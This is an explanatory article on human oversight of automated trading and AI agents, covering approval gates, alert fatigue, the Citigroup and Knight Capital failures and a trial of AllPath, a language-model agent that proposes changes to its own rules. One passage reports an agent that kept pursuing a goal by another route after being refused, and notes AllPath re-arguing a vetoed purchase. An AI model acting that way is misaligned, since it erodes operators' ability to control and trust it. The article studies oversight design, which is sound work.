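Selling winners early is the right decision if prices tend to fall back after rising. Of the 146 algorithms in the data, 25 consistently realised more of their gains than their losses, a pattern called the disposition effect. These 25 were profitable, and Liaudinskas found that their contrarian strategies, which bet on price reversals, fully explained the effect. Such strategies didn't explain it in human traders, and those who showed the effect performed significantly worse than those who didn't.

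The weather data are further evidence that the human effect is partly psychological, since a cold trip to work gives traders no obvious financial reason to treat gains and losses differently. An hour after the market opened, people's disposition effect was 1.5 points (about a fifth) stronger on mornings that were colder than usual for their city. The difference faded after 10:30, and algorithms showed no such pattern.

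None of the people in this comparison were supervising the algorithms, so it doesn't measure overrides. In Norges Bank's *When Machines Beat Bias*, a summary of the research, Liaudinskas infers that programmers are disciplined enough not to change their algorithms' settings impulsively during live trading. This is plausible, but the data record trades, not changes to settings. The algorithms also mostly followed fixed rules, so the result may not carry over to systems that learn from data, such as language-model agents.

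If operators treat a system's positions as these traders treated their own, their records will show that they closed winning positions and left losing ones open. That habit would be enough to turn a profit into a loss for the strategy with four large gains in every ten trades.

### Why operators interfere

Professional traders know about this risk and still have trouble with it. *High-frequency Trader Subjectivity* (Borch and Lange, 2017), which draws on interviews, observation and trading manuals, found that high-frequency traders struggled to keep their emotions from interfering with their algorithms and used techniques of self-discipline to limit their emotional attachment. Firms justify the move to algorithms partly by claiming that algorithms are less prone to emotional decisions than people, but automation had moved the problem from individual trades to the decision whether to intervene.

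People also interfere because they have seen the system make mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 participants. In one, 361 people played an admissions officer predicting business students' performance from their applications. Some first made 15 practice predictions and saw the results, some saw a statistical model's predictions and results, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

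The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human predictions. Dietvorst and colleagues explain that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

Operators see trading systems make many mistakes. A strategy that makes money on 55% of its trades loses on the other 45%, and will quite often lose on four in a row. An operator who checks the account every hour sees many more of these losses than one who reads a monthly statement for the same strategy.

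Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, argue instead that people prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and note that many already rely on algorithms, including for financial advice. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (2025) notes that researchers now dispute whether people are reluctant to use algorithms by default. The 2015 experiments help reconcile these findings. Most participants who knew nothing about the model's record chose to use it, and aversion appeared after participants saw it make errors. An operator may therefore trust a new system too much at first, then too little after a bad month.

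People are more willing to keep using an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to predict students' scores on a maths test, with the help of a model whose predictions were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model unchanged and not using it. A second group could adjust each of the model's predictions by up to 10 percentiles, and a third could replace 10 of its 20 predictions with their own. A fourth group saw the model's predictions and could use them however they liked.

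Participants were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could modify it, and their predictions were more accurate as a result. The amount of modification allowed had surprisingly little effect on that choice. In a later experiment, people whose adjustments were restricted were about as satisfied as those who could adjust freely, and they performed better in the long run.

Letting people make small changes to an algorithm's forecasts can help them even when the changes are poor, if it stops them from abandoning the algorithm altogether. Dietvorst and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people's changes often made an algorithm's forecasts worse.

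Allowing overrides can raise owners' average return, even if the overrides do worse than the system alone, because fewer owners abandon it. Suppose a trading system earns 8% a year if its owners leave it alone and 6% if they tinker with it, while owners who give up on it and trade by hand earn 2%. If half the owners give up when they can't make changes, the average return is 5%. If being allowed to tinker persuades 80% to stay and earn 6%, the average is 5.2%. Comparing their results with a shadow run of the untouched system would show a loss of two percentage points from tinkering. For an owner who would otherwise have switched the system off, the better comparison is with trading by hand.

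This argument rests on a psychological finding that people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, repeated the test with participants from two online platforms and only partly confirmed the finding. Letting people choose which learning algorithm to train also made them more accepting, but letting them change its inputs did not. Giving people control over both the training and the output worked no better than either one alone.

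A platform that wants customers to stop interfering could therefore let them make small changes within fixed limits. But none of these forecasting experiments had participants manage open positions. The urge to intervene may be stronger when people are watching a loss grow than when they are predicting a student's test score.

### Overrides outside the laboratory

None of these studies includes field data from 2025 or 2026 on investors or fund managers overruling their trading models. The Copenhagen data come from real trading but contain no overrides. The randomised trials of overrides at Zalando and the car-parts retailer had mixed results, and the car-parts retailer's helpful overrides may have been based on information from suppliers.

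Operators of trading systems probably have fewer such advantages. A buyer who hears from a supplier that a new part will sell well may be one of the few people who know, but news that a company's accounts were false reaches thousands of traders at once, many of whom have programs that react to headlines. By the time the operator sells, the price will usually reflect most of the news. The override may still stop the system from buying more, but it won't recover the loss.

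Operators are more likely to have an advantage when the problem is in their own system. Suppose a price feed freezes at $50 while the stock falls to $46. The program has no sign that the price is wrong, so it keeps placing buy orders at $50. An operator who compares the feed with another source can stop the orders and save up to $4 a share without predicting where the stock will go next.

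## What do approvals and warnings catch, and what slips past them?

An approval gate or a warning gives someone a last chance to stop an order or a new rule before it takes effect. In AllPath, the operator rejected two of the agent's proposals that had passed every check in the code. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings about a mistyped order, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

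### An agent that rewrites its own rules

After each trading day, AllPath's language model reviews the account and can propose changes to its own trading rules. For this review, Zhang gave the model tools to read market data, the trading record and the strategy files, but none to place orders or approve anything.

Code then makes three checks, none of which tests whether the change is a good idea. The strategy file must still be byte-for-byte identical to the version the agent worked from, so the proposal can't silently undo a more recent change. The new version number must be higher than the old one. And the proposal may change only the rules and the thesis, which is the written reason for holding the position. The agent can therefore move a stop-loss, but it can't give itself permission to trade without approval or switch off monitoring.

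A proposal that passes goes into an approval queue. The operator sees the agent's reasons next to the old and new versions of each changed rule, such as a stop-loss that would move from $140 to $150. The software recomputes these differences each time the operator opens the page, and warns if the file has changed since the agent made the proposal.

The operator can also let nightly proposals take effect as soon as they pass the checks. The main remaining safeguard is then the drawdown breaker, which restores the approval gate after a large fall in the account's value. The breaker never tripped during the trial, so its usefulness is unknown. It would also react late to a bad rule, because the account has to lose money first.

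### Six decisions and 56 automatic changes

From 11 to 27 August 2026, every nightly proposal needed the operator's approval. The agent made six proposals, and the operator approved four and vetoed two. The median delay was 8.8 hours.

The first approved proposal fixed a serious mistake that the agent had found in the Nvidia strategy during its nightly review. One rule was supposed to stop buying once the position reached 12% of the account. The rule gave this limit as 12, but the software expressed position sizes as fractions of the account, so the limit should have been 0.12. The position would never reach 12 times the size of the account, so the limit had no effect. The code had accepted it because 12 is a valid number.

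The vetoed proposals concerned two chipmakers, Nvidia and TSMC. Both stocks had risen well above the prices at which the agent's rules called for buying more, so the agent proposed buying near the current price instead. For Nvidia, it also proposed raising the limits on position size. The operator believed that chip stocks move in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall.

The first veto didn't stop the agent from making much the same argument about another chipmaker, and that proposal was vetoed six days after the first. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what AI agents may do, described an agent that carried on by another route after several refusals. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the boundary.

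From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, nightly proposals needed no approval. The system applied 56 of them, each within about two minutes, and the code rejected none. Thirty-two changed strategies on the paper account, and 24 were for the ledger of the operator's real holdings.

The operator still had to approve changes that the agent proposed in chat. Over the same weeks, the agent proposed 57 changes. The operator approved 53 and rejected one, and newer drafts replaced the other three. The approval rate was probably high because the operator had often discussed the change with the agent beforehand.

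The 56 automatic changes added 19 new rules. The operator removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days and a maximum of 17. Four of the 11 were the same rule for selling options, which the agent added to four strategies on 31 August and the operator removed from all four on 8 September. The 11 removals therefore represent at most eight separate decisions.

### Was the operator right?

The vetoes and removals do not show whether the operator or the agent was right. The vetoed purchases might have made money, and Zhang reports neither shadow runs of them nor the account's return. Both vetoes also rested on the same view of chip shares, so even shadow runs would provide little more than one test of that view. Zhang also points out that an operator may remove a rule while reorganising a strategy for other reasons.

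The trial has other limits. Its only operator was the paper's first author, who recorded the reason for the vetoes two to three weeks later. No money was at risk. The two periods can't be compared fairly because the market rallied in August and behaved differently in September. Two vetoes in six decisions are compatible with a long-run veto rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

The trial does show that a person can object to proposals that such code can't reject, and that the operator kept reviewing rules after giving up the power to approve them in advance. But a rule awaiting approval can't trade, whereas the rules that the operator later removed had typically been in force for eight days. That may be acceptable for a rule that can buy $500 of shares, but it is far too long for one that can open a position at 10 times leverage.

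Waiting for approval can also cost money. According to the agent's own notes, orders that needed approval were delayed by about 20 to 120 minutes, long enough for volatile shares to move past the intended price. A rule to sell shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 ended in a sale at $1,038, about 1.1% lower. A delay will sometimes improve the price, so one bad sale is weak evidence of the average cost.

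### How $58 million became $444 billion

In the Citigroup case the roles were reversed, with software checking a person's instruction to a trading algorithm. Two British regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees conduct in financial markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order minute by minute.

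On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader at the bank's London trading arm wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The order form accepted either a dollar value or a number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth nearly $7,700, so the form created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

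The trader checked the size, but in a box that multiplied the number of units by the index price. Because the price feed was down, the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the same screen showed the correct total.

At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 of them were hard blocks and the rest were soft. Most of the soft warnings concerned orders for individual stocks that exceeded $50 million or 30% of the average daily volume. The bank also had a soft block on whole baskets above $100 million, but that warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price, showed only that the software couldn't find the basket's value.

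The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode the warnings without scrolling down. The hard blocks still removed 58 orders. The trader then clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended to sell.

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
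| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the next system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | Parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic controls blocked $255 billion before the algorithm started. The algorithm then limited the damage by selling in small slices over the day, and its own controls suspended most of the orders. It still sold about $100 million of shares a minute for almost 14 minutes. A broad index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes, and the bank lost $48 million.

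A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the incident, but the London desk had none. London did have a hard block of $2 billion on each stock, but this allowed a basket of 349 stocks to reach almost $700 billion. Three days after the incident, the bank cut that limit to $250 million, which would still allow a basket of 349 stocks to reach $87 billion. The following week, London adopted the limit of $4 billion per basket, which is far more effective against this kind of mistake.

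### Alerts that nobody acted on

People were also supposed to be watching the orders as they traded. Within six seconds of the start, the monitoring software produced 284 alerts, one for each order above $25 million. The team that normally handled them was on leave and had been one member short for a year. The staff covering for it, who usually monitored clients' orders, called other trading desks and checked the news to find out why the market was falling. They didn't escalate the alerts, even though the monitoring screen linked them all to a single desk and trader.

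A second team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. When nobody replied, the team followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while looking at a different screen, which should have shown a positive exposure of $1.075 billion from the client's trade. It showed a negative exposure of $800 million, which was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the order and succeeded at 09:10:30.

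The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, each after a 30% reduction for settling. Both regulators criticised the pop-up's design, the missing hard blocks and the poor monitoring. The PRA's fine also covered wider weaknesses in the firm's trading controls between 2018 and 2022.

### Alert fatigue

An earlier incident on the same desk helps explain the trader's behaviour. In November 2020, a trader closed a pop-up that correctly warned of price limits on a set of orders. According to the PRA, this trader said the pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. An internal audit in August 2020 had found that nobody was checking whether traders' overrides in the order system were appropriate.

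Alert fatigue is the tendency to dismiss warnings after receiving too many of them, especially irrelevant ones. Suppose a trading desk sends 10,000 orders a month, five of which contain a serious mistake. A warning that appears for all five mistakes and 2% of the good orders will appear about 205 times, so a trader who always dismisses it will be right 98% of the time. A stricter warning might appear for only four of the mistakes and 0.1% of the good orders, or 14 times. If traders read one in ten of the frequent warnings but half of the rare ones, the frequent warning stops one mistake every two months and the rare one two a month.

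Hospitals have studied alert fatigue for longer than trading firms, because their software warns doctors about drug interactions and recommended tests. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) analysed more than 1.2 million reminders to 112 clinicians in and around New York. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated earlier ones for the same patient.

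Clinicians who saw more patients were no more likely to dismiss reminders, and responses to new reminders didn't decline over the following months. This suggests that the number of reminders and their repetition matter more than workload or familiarity. But the study was observational and didn't vary how many reminders clinicians received. Dismissing a repeated reminder may also have been the right decision. Citigroup's pop-up had the same kind of repetition, with hundreds of near-identical lines about single stocks.

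Permission prompts from AI agents now cause similar problems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

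The company was arguing for replacing these prompts with an automated check, and the testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands in their own work, they would still miss more than half. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers stopped only six that it had missed, so using both would have raised the share caught to 89.6%.

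In AllPath, by contrast, the operator made every rejection and the code made none, most likely because the two tests involved different kinds of mistake. Software can often recognise a command that would destroy data, but deciding whether to buy chip shares after a rally requires a judgement about the future, and AllPath's code had no rule for that. Human review is therefore most useful for decisions that the automatic checks don't cover, and having people repeat those checks takes up their attention for little gain.

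People who receive too many approval requests may also stop reviewing them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and classes 80 as involving automatic approval. Some users let the agent act without asking because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. A Robinhood customer whose agent trades often could turn off approval for the same reason.

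Fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers, though. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who wrote their own permission rules saw fewer prompts about actions that went beyond their task, but they approved more of those actions. Users in this group approved 133 of the 148 such actions that went ahead. The prompts covered only actions that users had chosen to decide case by case, so the comparison with other groups isn't exact.

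People may pay more attention to a plan than to its individual steps. Anthropic reports that its users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. Part of the gap must exist because most single steps are harmless. AllPath's operator vetoed two of six nightly rule changes but only one of 12 orders, though with so few cases the difference could easily be chance. Approving a trading rule once, with firm limits on what it can do, is probably a better use of an operator's time than approving every order it produces.

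### Automation bias

Unlike a warning, a request for approval comes with a recommendation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and to discount information that contradicts them. An operator may approve a bad trade because the agent has made a good case for it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced group's accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced group's fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

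The effect isn't always this large. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that the general public followed incorrect advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US military academy at West Point. Tasks differ in how often the advice is wrong and how easily people can check it. A trading proposal is hard to check because nobody knows at the time whether the price will rise.

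Rejecting a suggestion should take no more effort than accepting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra work. Rejecting also took more work in Citigroup's pop-up, where both buttons took one click but "Cancel all" would have meant rebuilding the basket.

The best protection may be an expectation the person formed independently of the system. Citigroup's trader recognised the mistake on seeing an exposure that didn't match the intended one, and AllPath's operator vetoed purchases because they already had a view on chip shares. Software could use such expectations by asking the trader to type the intended total before it displays its own calculation. Citigroup's system would then have compared $58 million with $444 billion, and could have blocked the basket without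 relying on the trader to notice the difference.

### Designing an approval screen

An approval screen that describes only the next action may leave out what makes it harmful. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a report. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

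The same can happen in trading. Suppose the operator's instructions limit chipmakers to 30% of the account, and the agent asks to buy $2,000 of AMD. The order is within the cap for a single trade, but together with last week's purchases it would bring chipmakers to 45%.

Hossain and colleagues asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or reject an agent's actions, half of which broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four screens and made 12 decisions:

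| What the screen contained | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

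Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens is less certain, because its 95% interval runs from 19.7 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions and took twice as long as with the short description.

The consequence shown to an operator is also only as reliable as the software that works it out. In a separate test, Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, missing 13. If a screen usually warns of danger, an operator may take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety and approve those actions more readily.

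Their design treats missing information as a separate result, "unknown", and can block an action for that reason alone. At Citigroup, one part of the software replaced the missing price with −1 and another reported that it couldn't find the basket's value, yet the order could still go ahead. A system should block any order whose size it can't calculate.

For a trading order, the screen should also show what has changed since the system proposed it. AllPath's screen compares the current price with the trigger price and shows whether the order would fill now or at the next market opening. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action. For a purchase, the screen could show the cost of buying the shares and reselling them.

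The timing of a warning also matters. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. A trader trying to send an urgent order is in a similar position, so a warning about a limit may get more attention if it appears while the trader is still setting the order's size.

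### When a warning isn't enough

Some mistakes need a hard block. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software had flagged at a Shanghai hospital. Reminders, which doctors could ignore, stopped 1.0% of the prescriptions they flagged. Warnings, which required the doctor to change the prescription or give a reason, stopped 54.2%, and mandatory blocks stopped 96.9%.

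The three levels covered different kinds of problem, which may explain part of this difference. One problem, the dose of a nasal spray, accounted for 37% of all the prescriptions the system stopped. Doctors who gave a reason went ahead 97% of the time, so asking for a reason may do more to create a record than to change the decision.

Linklaters' *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, a law firm's commentary on the case, lists four hard blocks that the regulators now expect. They cover the value of a whole basket, the value of an order in one stock, the order's size relative to average daily volume, and how far the price may move.

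Hard blocks can do harm when they stop a necessary action. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites a case in which an alert that was almost impossible to override led to clinically important delays in treatment. In trading, a cap on order value could prevent an operator from selling a losing position. AllPath avoids this for options by never applying its value caps to orders that close a position.

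Designers also have to decide what happens if nobody answers. At the Shanghai hospital, if a pharmacist didn't respond to a review request within 30 seconds, the system issued the prescription. A sensible default for a trading agent is to let unanswered requests for new positions expire, so that it doesn't spend money without anyone's agreement. Orders that reduce risk, such as stop-loss sales, should go ahead, because otherwise a losing position could stay open while the operator sleeps.

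## What happens between a failure and the moment trading stops?

When a faulty program gets past every approval and warning, the size of the loss depends on how quickly someone stops it and on what it has bought or sold by then. Suppose that at 10:00 a program starts buying a thinly traded stock by mistake, and every minute it pays $10,000 for shares worth $9,500. The response might go like this:

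| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Detection | At 10:04, the operator notices that the position is too large |
| Diagnosis | By 10:15, a programmer finds that the program isn't counting its own purchases |
| Decision | At 10:18, a manager agrees to stop the program |
| Halt | At 10:20, the kill switch takes effect |
| Open positions | The operator sells the unwanted shares over the next hour |
| Reconciliation | Staff compare their own records of orders, positions and cash with the broker's |
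| Restart | The next morning, the repaired program starts again with a lower cap on purchases |
| Review | A week later, the firm works out why no automatic check stopped the purchases |

A rough estimate of the loss is:

loss ≈ loss rate × time to halt + cost of closing what remains

The program loses $500 a minute. By 10:20 it has lost $10,000 and holds shares worth $190,000. If selling them costs 1% of their value, the total loss is $11,900.

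An operator who used the kill switch as soon as they noticed the problem could have stopped the program by 10:06 and lost only $3,570. Stopping earlier reduces both parts of the loss because the program has less time to build up a position. The steps therefore don't have to follow the order of the table, and an operator rarely needs to know the cause of a fault before stopping the program.

The formula assumes a steady loss rate, which real incidents rarely have. It also leaves out fines, lost customers and any price moves while the operator is still selling.

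### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software traded out of control for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, investigated. Its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to code that Knight had stopped using nine years earlier.

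Knight's order router split large orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had abandoned in 2003. Power Peg sent out small orders until a counter showed that it had filled the original order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different part of the router and didn't retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders even once the original order was filled.

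In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which would begin on 1 August. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on.

The router ran on eight servers. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician failed to copy it to one server. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. On seven servers the flag now started the new code, while on the eighth it still started Power Peg.

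### Unread emails and a failed repair

The first signs of trouble came an hour and a half before the market opened, when fixing the eighth server would have cost almost nothing. Some early orders carried the flag, so from 8:01 Knight's software emailed a group of staff. By 9:30 it had sent 97 messages that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

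After the market opened at 9:30, Power Peg turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, averaging about 100 shares each. A cap on the size of each order would have let nearly all of these trades through. The router needed a check on the running total, so that it could never buy more than 500 shares for a 500-share order. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the 212 orders were complete, but it didn't send this information to the router.

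Knight employees and stock exchange officials noticed the problem and sent alarmed messages to the firm's managers within minutes, according to *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012). Senior staff could also see a large position building up in an account that held trades the software couldn't match to any unfilled order.

That account had a limit of $2 million, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The monitoring software showed positions without their limits, so staff had to remember them. The software also produced no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, it was hard for staff to work out where these trades were coming from.

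Knight had no procedure for responding to such an incident, and its technology staff had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. They searched for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly.

Removing the new code from the seven servers made matters worse, although undoing the latest change is often a sensible first response to a software fault. Incoming orders still carried the flag, and without the new code the flag started Power Peg on those servers too. If the router spread orders evenly, the share of affected orders rose from one in eight to all of them. Disconnecting the router from the exchanges would have stopped the faulty trading whatever the cause was.

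Other firms had a simple command to stop trading. One former high-speed trader told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a delay of even a minute or two would have surprised him. Knight had an automatic shutdown for some of one trading group's strategies, triggered when their losses passed a limit, but the router had nothing similar. According to Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012), Knight had disabled the faulty program by 10:15.

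### Ten million dollars a minute

Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, put the cost at about $10 million a minute, the total loss divided by 45 minutes. Knight's own figure rose slightly over the following weeks to $461.1 million, of which $457.6 million came from trading and the rest from related costs (Knight Capital Group, 2012).

Knight probably didn't lose money at that rate while the router was running. When the router stopped, the firm held about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others, meaning it didn't own those shares and would have to buy them back. Its own orders had distorted many of the prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%. Popper writes that the losses appear to have occurred when Knight had to sell overvalued shares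 back into the market at lower prices.

The $10 million a minute therefore already includes the cost of closing the positions, and adding that cost again would count it twice. Another way to apply the formula is to treat almost the whole loss as closing cost. The positions totalled $6.65 billion, so they grew by an average of about $148 million a minute, and closing them cost about 7% of their value, which again comes to roughly $10 million for each minute of delay.

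At this average rate, stopping the router after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The actual loss would probably have been lower, because the fault built up gradually. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that trading volume across the whole exchange was 12% above the previous week's average in the first minute and 116% above it in the third. It peaked at 9:58 at about six times the usual level. Smaller positions are also usually cheaper to close per share, because selling them moves the price less.

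The SEC's order doesn't give the time of the failed repair, so it isn't clear how much of the peak the repair caused.

Knight announced the next day that it had traded out of all the positions, according to The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the accumulated shares at a discount. Selling everything to one buyer fixes the size of the loss at once, whereas selling gradually may get a better price but leaves the firm exposed to price changes in the meantime.

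Knight's main risk was that the stocks it had pushed up would fall back while the ones it had pushed down recovered, so that it would lose money on both. A general fall in the market was a smaller risk because Knight's holdings and short positions nearly balanced. If every share price had risen or fallen by 1%, their combined value would have changed by only about $3.5 million.

The loss exceeded Knight's revenue for the previous quarter, which was $289 million. The firm raised $400 million from investors five days after the incident and merged with another trading company the following year. According to the SEC (2013), Knight also paid $12 million to settle the agency's charges, in the first case under a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of their market access.

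### The incident before the incident

Knight had an earlier chance to find these weaknesses. In October 2011, it ran a weekend exercise with test data, and one trading desk was still using that data to generate prices when the market opened on Monday. The mistake cost almost $7.5 million.

To prevent that particular mistake from recurring, Knight restricted the desk's system to market hours, made it stop quoting prices after a trade, and added the test data to a checklist. It didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders, or what would stop them if they did. The SEC criticised the firm for reacting too narrowly.

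A broader review would have started from the fact that a system had traded on bad information and nothing had stopped it. The same thing happened with the router ten months later, from a different cause. Firms can't predict every cause, but a limit on total losses or positions protects against many of them.

### Tyler Capital loses sight of its orders

A much better organised response took almost as long. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) describes an outage at Tyler Capital, a London firm with about 50 staff that used machine learning to trade futures on a Chicago exchange. Two undersea cables, laid far apart for safety, carried the firm's high-speed connection across the Atlantic. In February 2017, a ship dragging its anchor cut both cables.

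Tyler Capital's trading system ran on a server next to the exchange's computers in Illinois, so it kept trading normally. But the people in London could no longer monitor its orders closely. They learned of the problem from an automatic alert and followed an incident procedure the firm had written in advance.

The procedure put the head of trading in charge. He switched on a slower monitoring tool provided by the exchange, then worked with the firm's engineers, the network company and the exchange to establish the cause of the outage and its likely effect on the business. He decided the slower tool wasn't good enough and pressed the kill switch almost 30 minutes after the firm learned of the outage.

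The connection returned about 12 hours later. Staff then checked the whole system and reconciled all orders with extra care, while a backup network kept running for another 12 hours. Staff later reviewed the cause of the outage and their response.

Tyler Capital had no faulty program to stop, so the risk was that something else would go wrong while nobody could see it. Suppose a firm earns $20,000 an hour and an unwatched fault would cost it $50 million. Halting for 12 hours gives up $240,000 of profit, which is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault during the outage is more than about 0.5%.

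The half-hour delay was also less serious than it looks, because stopping after 30 minutes still avoided about 96% of the risk if a fault was equally likely at any time during the 12 hours. At Knight, by contrast, the fault was already under way, and 30 minutes at the average rate of loss cost about $300 million.

Min and Borch point out that 30 minutes isn't fast when algorithms act in microseconds, although they expect that most firms would respond much faster to a critical failure. A firm could avoid most of this delay by deciding beforehand how long its system may trade without full monitoring. If the limit were two minutes, the server in Illinois could cancel its orders after that long without a signal from London. This would work even if every cable had failed, because the server wouldn't need to receive a command.

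Tyler Capital also rehearsed for worse incidents. In autumn 2018, it hired an American law firm to simulate a disaster in which several failures combined to build up large positions while the monitoring was defective. Staff had to loosen some of the system's controls to make the scenario possible. The lawyers judged Tyler Capital's protections extremely strong, but the company still tightened some monitoring procedures as a result of the exercise.

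Tyler Capital may not be typical, and its managers had an interest in looking good, since they let the researchers name the firm and hoped to set a standard for the industry. Min and Borch checked what they were told against internal documents and interviews across the firm, and concluded that it had probably gone further than most of its competitors.

### AllPath's silent failures

Knight and Tyler Capital both learned of their problems within minutes. The operator of AllPath, the personal trading agent described earlier, took up to several days, because the screens gave no sign that anything was wrong. Zhang lists 20 defects and incidents, of which 13 came to light in a review before the code went live and six arose in live operation. (The last is a design decision.)

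The most serious incident left all four of the agent's live strategies unmonitored for days. The strategies were still marked as drafts, and the software monitors only active strategies, so none of their stop-losses could trigger. Every page displayed them as if they were running normally. The operator eventually found the problem by hand. AllPath now shows a permanent "not monitored" badge and the time of the software's last check wherever such a strategy appears.

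An unmonitored strategy loses nothing extra until the price reaches a level at which the strategy should have acted. If a $10,000 position has a stop-loss 10% below the current price, the operator could go a year without noticing that the stop-loss doesn't work. If the price then falls 25%, the position loses $2,500 instead of roughly $1,000.

In another incident, the screen showed the time an order was submitted as the time it was filled. The agent had submitted the order at 16:27 on a Monday, after the market had closed, and the broker filled it at 9:34 on Tuesday. For those 17 hours, the operator was wrong about what the account held. An operator who thinks an order has already been filled might, for example, sell another holding overnight to balance shares the account doesn't yet own.

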